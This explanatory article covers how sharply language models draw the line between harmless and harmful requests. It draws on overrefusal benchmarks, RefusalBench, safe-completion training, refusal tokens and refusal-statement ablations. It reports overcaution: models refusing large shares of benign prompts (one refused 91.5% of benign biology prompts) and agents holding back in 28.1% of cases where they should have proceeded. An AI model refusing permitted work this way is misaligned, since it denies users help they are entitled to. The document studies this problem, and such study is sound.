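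The model with the steep boundary makes fewer mistakes on the first try because it rarely departs from its usual decision, but it tends to repeat the mistakes it does make. Most of the harmless requests it refuses once are still unanswered after five tries, so users have to reword them or give up. The model with the gentle boundary answers nearly all harmless requests within five tries, but also half of the harmful ones.

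Real models look more like the second column. When *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* retested refused prompts, only about one in ten got mixed verdicts.

### How often models refuse harmless requests in 2026

The same study sent each prompt from several overrefusal benchmarks once to six commercial models in August 2026. The table gives the lowest and highest refusal rates among the six.

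| Benchmark of harmless prompts | Prompts | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (safe prompts only) | 250 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| PHTest (harmless prompts only) | 2,027 | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% | 45.2% |

Models now refuse very few of the harmless prompts in XSTest and OKTest. These are among the oldest overrefusal benchmarks, and developers have had years to train against such prompts, so the low rates may not carry over to new ones. Refusal rates still differ between models on FalseReject, a newer set of prompts built to provoke mistaken refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate and Gemini 3 Flash the lowest. These rates count only refusals that the models wrote themselves. Claude Opus 5's rate of 15.7%, for example, excludes another 13.0% of prompts that an outside classifier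 blocked.

These rates don't estimate how often ordinary users meet mistaken refusals, because the benchmarks use prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. Some of the labels may also be debatable, especially in the harder sets.

AI agents can also hold back when they should act. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether agents proceed with an action or hold back, taking the majority verdict of five trials. Across the models and settings tested, agents held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, but proceeded in only 1.0% of those where they should have held back. Many of the cases were designed to tempt agents into excessive caution, so the 28.1% figure probably overstates how often they wrongly hold back in everyday work.

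*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 models between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they answered harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and answered 11.7% of harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% and answered 0.3%. If models differed only in where their boundaries lay, those that refused more harmless requests would answer fewer harmful ones, so some models seem to be better than others at telling the two kinds of request apart. With only 21 models, though, the data are also compatible with a true correlation as strong as −0.46. Moving any one model's boundary would still reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

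### Why a refusal rate misranks models

A refusal rate can be misleading by itself. In May 2026, the 19 models in *RefusalBench* refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same 141 biology prompts. To interpret that range, we need to know which prompts each model refused.

The benchmark assigns each prompt to a tier by fixed rules about the protein it names. Benign prompts name human proteins with no biosecurity flag. Borderline prompts name proteins from organisms that require high-containment laboratories or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens. Dual-use prompts name toxins, or proteins from organisms under the strictest controls. For example, among prompts requesting a molecule that binds tightly to a protein, the benign one names a common human drug target, the borderline one names a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use one names a staphylococcal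 toxin.

The researchers also wrote 15 positive controls, prompts that any well-trained model should refuse. Each is a request for practical help making something more harmful, with no stated medical or defensive purpose. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time, and three refused only once in 75 tries.

*RefusalBench* uses Youden's J to measure how well a model separates the tiers. J is the refusal rate on prompts the model should refuse minus the refusal rate on benign prompts, so it is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none. The benchmark calculates J twice, once with the dual-use prompts and once with the positive controls.

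| Model | Refused, all tiers | Refused, benign | Refused, positive controls | J, dual-use | J, positive controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
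| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Kimi refused the most and Llama the least, but neither separated the tiers. Grok separated them best on both measures, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Gemini looks poor on one measure and excellent on the other. Which measure is fairer depends on whether a model should refuse dual-use requests that have a legitimate research purpose, a question *RefusalBench* leaves to experts.

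Youden's J does not measure steepness. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, J fell by about two thirds, which *RefusalBench* describes as worse calibration. But both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the fall came entirely from extra refusals of benign ones. Moving the midpoint x₀ towards the benign end would produce the same result at any steepness k. The live *RefusalBench* leaderboard has since added Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of the benign prompts, though two of the three judges had changed by then.

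### Partial answers in place of a verdict

A developer can also try to avoid the all-or-nothing choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* illustrates the problem with two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". Its response depended on the apparent intent, although the information would be equally dangerous either way.

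OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, judges the reply. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, two reward models then score each reply from 0 to 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h), and the reward is their product:

r = h · s.

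A reply must be both safe and helpful to get a high reward, so a dangerous reply gets none and a flat refusal gets little. A reply can also help indirectly, for example by explaining a risk or suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal.

A simplified case shows how this reward can make a model's replies change gradually rather than abruptly. In this case, d is the amount of detail in a reply, from 0 to 1, and H is how dangerous the subject is. If helpfulness is d, safety is 1 − Hd (or zero if that is negative), and the reward is their product, then the best d is 1/(2H), or 1 if H is 0.5 or less. As H rises above 0.5, the best d falls smoothly, reaching 0.5 when H is 1 and 0.25 when H is 2. A model that could only answer in full or give a refusal worth 0.1 would switch abruptly from answering to refusing at H = 0.9.

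The model can still be very consistent about how much help it gives. If H is 1, β is 0.01 and the starting model favours no particular level of detail, the formula for the optimum of preference training gives an average d of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.07. A sharp boundary could return in another form if the safety score dropped suddenly at some level of detail.

OpenAI used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT to compare two otherwise matched models, one trained to refuse and one trained on safe completions. Safe completions made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. That gain is partly due to the scale itself, which scores a hard refusal 1 and general safety advice 2. Human raters also compared replies to 2,000 prompts about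 illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

The downside was a slight increase in unsafe replies to malicious prompts about illicit activity, though the paper suggests these were mostly less severe. In a test of 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, but the two models differ in much more than safety training.

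Later results suggest that flat refusals remain common. In *RefusalBench*, GPT-5.5 directly refused in 87.2% of its replies to dual-use requests and partly complied in only 6.8%, though some of these refusals may have come from filters. Gemini 3.1 Pro partly complied in 64.3%. *RefusalBench* did not assess how much useful information the partial answers contained, and they could range from a complete protocol with a disclaimer to harmless background. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, which fully complied in 17% of replies and partly complied in only 4%.

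Other methods change how a model refuses without changing whether it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model's activations towards explanations and constructive alternatives while keeping the existing refusal boundary. This could still help users, because in earlier research that Li and colleagues review, people rated brief denials as more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale that could capture such differences. The scale runs from no refusal to a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation.

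### A threshold that developers can adjust

With refusal tokens, a model still either refuses or answers, but a developer can adjust when it refuses without retraining it. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on replies that each began with a special token marking the reply as a refusal or an answer. The model learned to predict this token before writing the reply. At run time, the program inserts the refusal token whenever its probability exceeds a threshold T, which the developer chooses.

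A probability above T is the same as log-odds of refusing above log(T/(1 − T)). If the token's probability follows the logistic curve, the boundary therefore moves from x₀ to

x₀ − log(T/(1 − T))/k.

A threshold T of 0.5 leaves the boundary in place. A T of 0.1 moves it 2.2 points toward caution on the ten-point scale when k is 1, but only 0.22 points when k is 10. The sharper the model's own decision is, the less a given change in T moves the boundary. The threshold also makes the boundary sharper, because it removes the randomness from the choice of token.

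Jain and colleagues tested the method on CoCoNot, a set of 1,000 requests that a model should decline for various reasons and 379 similar ones that it should answer. With one refusal token, lowering T to 0.1 raised refusals in most categories, but it also raised mistaken refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. Separate tokens for different kinds of refusal gave finer control. Setting T to 0.1 for requests that treat the model as a person and for questions without a definite answer raised correct refusals from about 85% to 90% for the former and 94% for the latter, while mistaken refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

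Training with the token also made the verdict more consistent, even without a threshold. For 87% of requests, all five replies gave the same verdict, compared with 81% for a model trained without the token. But the judge still labelled 46 of the 323 replies that followed an answer token as refusals. The predicted refusal rate also differed from the real one by 27 percentage points on average, so a developer can't treat the token's probability as a direct estimate of how often the model will refuse.

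Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data helped at least as much as the token did. The lookalikes reduced the share of requests the model wrongly refused from 31.8% to 18.2%, and the token then reduced it to 13.3%. Most of CoCoNot's categories have nothing to do with danger, and the model already refused about 99% of the safety requests, so we can learn little from these results about adjusting a safety boundary.

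### Explaining a refusal without announcing it

Developers can remove the sentence that normally states the refusal, instead of adding a token that marks the decision to refuse or comply. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the safety replies used for fine-tuning into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only the form of the safety replies.

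| Safety replies used in training | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless answered | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answered | Mistral-7B: harmless answered | Mistral-7B: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Statement only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

The harmless prompts in this table come from XSTest and the harmful ones from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark. Removing the statement greatly reduced false refusals but let through a few more harmful requests. It did not let through more across four benchmarks of harder or disguised attacks, where Llama complied with an average of 20% of harmful prompts after rationale-only training and 21% after standard training.

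Much of the over-refusal seems to come from the fixed opening. Models trained with the refusal statement had lower first-token entropy on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that sound risky, so their openings were more predictable. When Kim and Kim replaced the refusal statement with "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, Llama answered only 44% of the XSTest prompts, even though the phrase isn't a refusal. With 15 different refusal statements it answered 55%, still well below the 71% with rationales alone.

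A model can also learn to associate a repeated opening with a single word. In another test, the training replies began with a refusal statement only when the request contained a chosen word, such as "money". The model then answered 36% of harmless questions about money, down from 60% after training on rationales alone. For "shoot", the rate fell from 88% to 72%.

It is unclear how much this would help the leading commercial models. The model from Kim and Kim's standard training failed to answer 61% of XSTest's harmless prompts, whereas the commercial models tested in August 2026 refused at most 2.8%. The study also used greedy decoding, so its results can't show whether the boundary became less sharp.

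### Whether a sharp boundary is desirable

The main argument for a sharp boundary is that it treats people alike. If a model answers a request 40% of the time, two people with the same need can get opposite results by luck. Anyone who keeps asking for something dangerous will also eventually get it.

Sharp verdicts are also easier to audit. In *RefusalBench*, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict in 697 of 703 matched trials. *RefusalBench* could then identify 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 had begun to refuse, 21 of them benign, and none that it had stopped refusing. If a new version instead changed a prompt's refusal rate from 40% to 50%, a tester would need about 390 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

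Predictability also matters when a model runs a long task. If the model has a 5% chance of refusing at each of ten steps, about 40% of runs will fail. A model that always refuses one step is no more helpful, but a scientist will discover the problem on the first run and can use another tool for that step.

The case against a sharp boundary is that a model rarely knows who is asking. Sharpness means that everyone who sends the same request gets the same answer, so a mistake affects all of them. In *RefusalBench*, the four Claude services together refused 83.6% of enzyme-design prompts about ordinary human proteins. Those refusals repeatedly affect the same field of research. Small cues can also influence the decision too much. The wording of the two pyrotechnics requests sent to o3 was weak evidence of the person's intentions, and anyone with bad intentions could choose the innocent version.

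Uncertainty about the user does not justify a random verdict, however. Suppose 99 of every 100 people who send a request have good reasons. Helping each of them is worth 1, and helping the other person does harm c. If the model answers with probability p, the expected benefit is

p(99 − c).

This is a straight line in p, so the best choice is either always to answer or never to answer, depending on whether c is below 99.

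A partial answer can be better than either a full answer or a refusal. If a full answer gives honest users a total benefit of 99 and enables expected harm of c = 200, its expected value is −101, while a refusal has a value of 0. A high-level answer that gives honest users 60% of the benefit but enables only 5% of the harm has a value of 59.4 − 10, or 49.4. This works only if the useful information can be separated from the dangerous information, which is easier for a question about how a type of crime works than for a request for one dangerous number.

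A model could also use better evidence about the user. *RefusalBench* tested four alternative system prompts on five models, including one saying the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work. Across the four prompts, the overall refusal rates of the two Claude services varied by at most 6.7 percentage points. Anyone can type such a claim, so a provider has reason to give it little weight. With verified accounts, a model could respond differently to the same request from different users, and each decision would remain as predictable as before.
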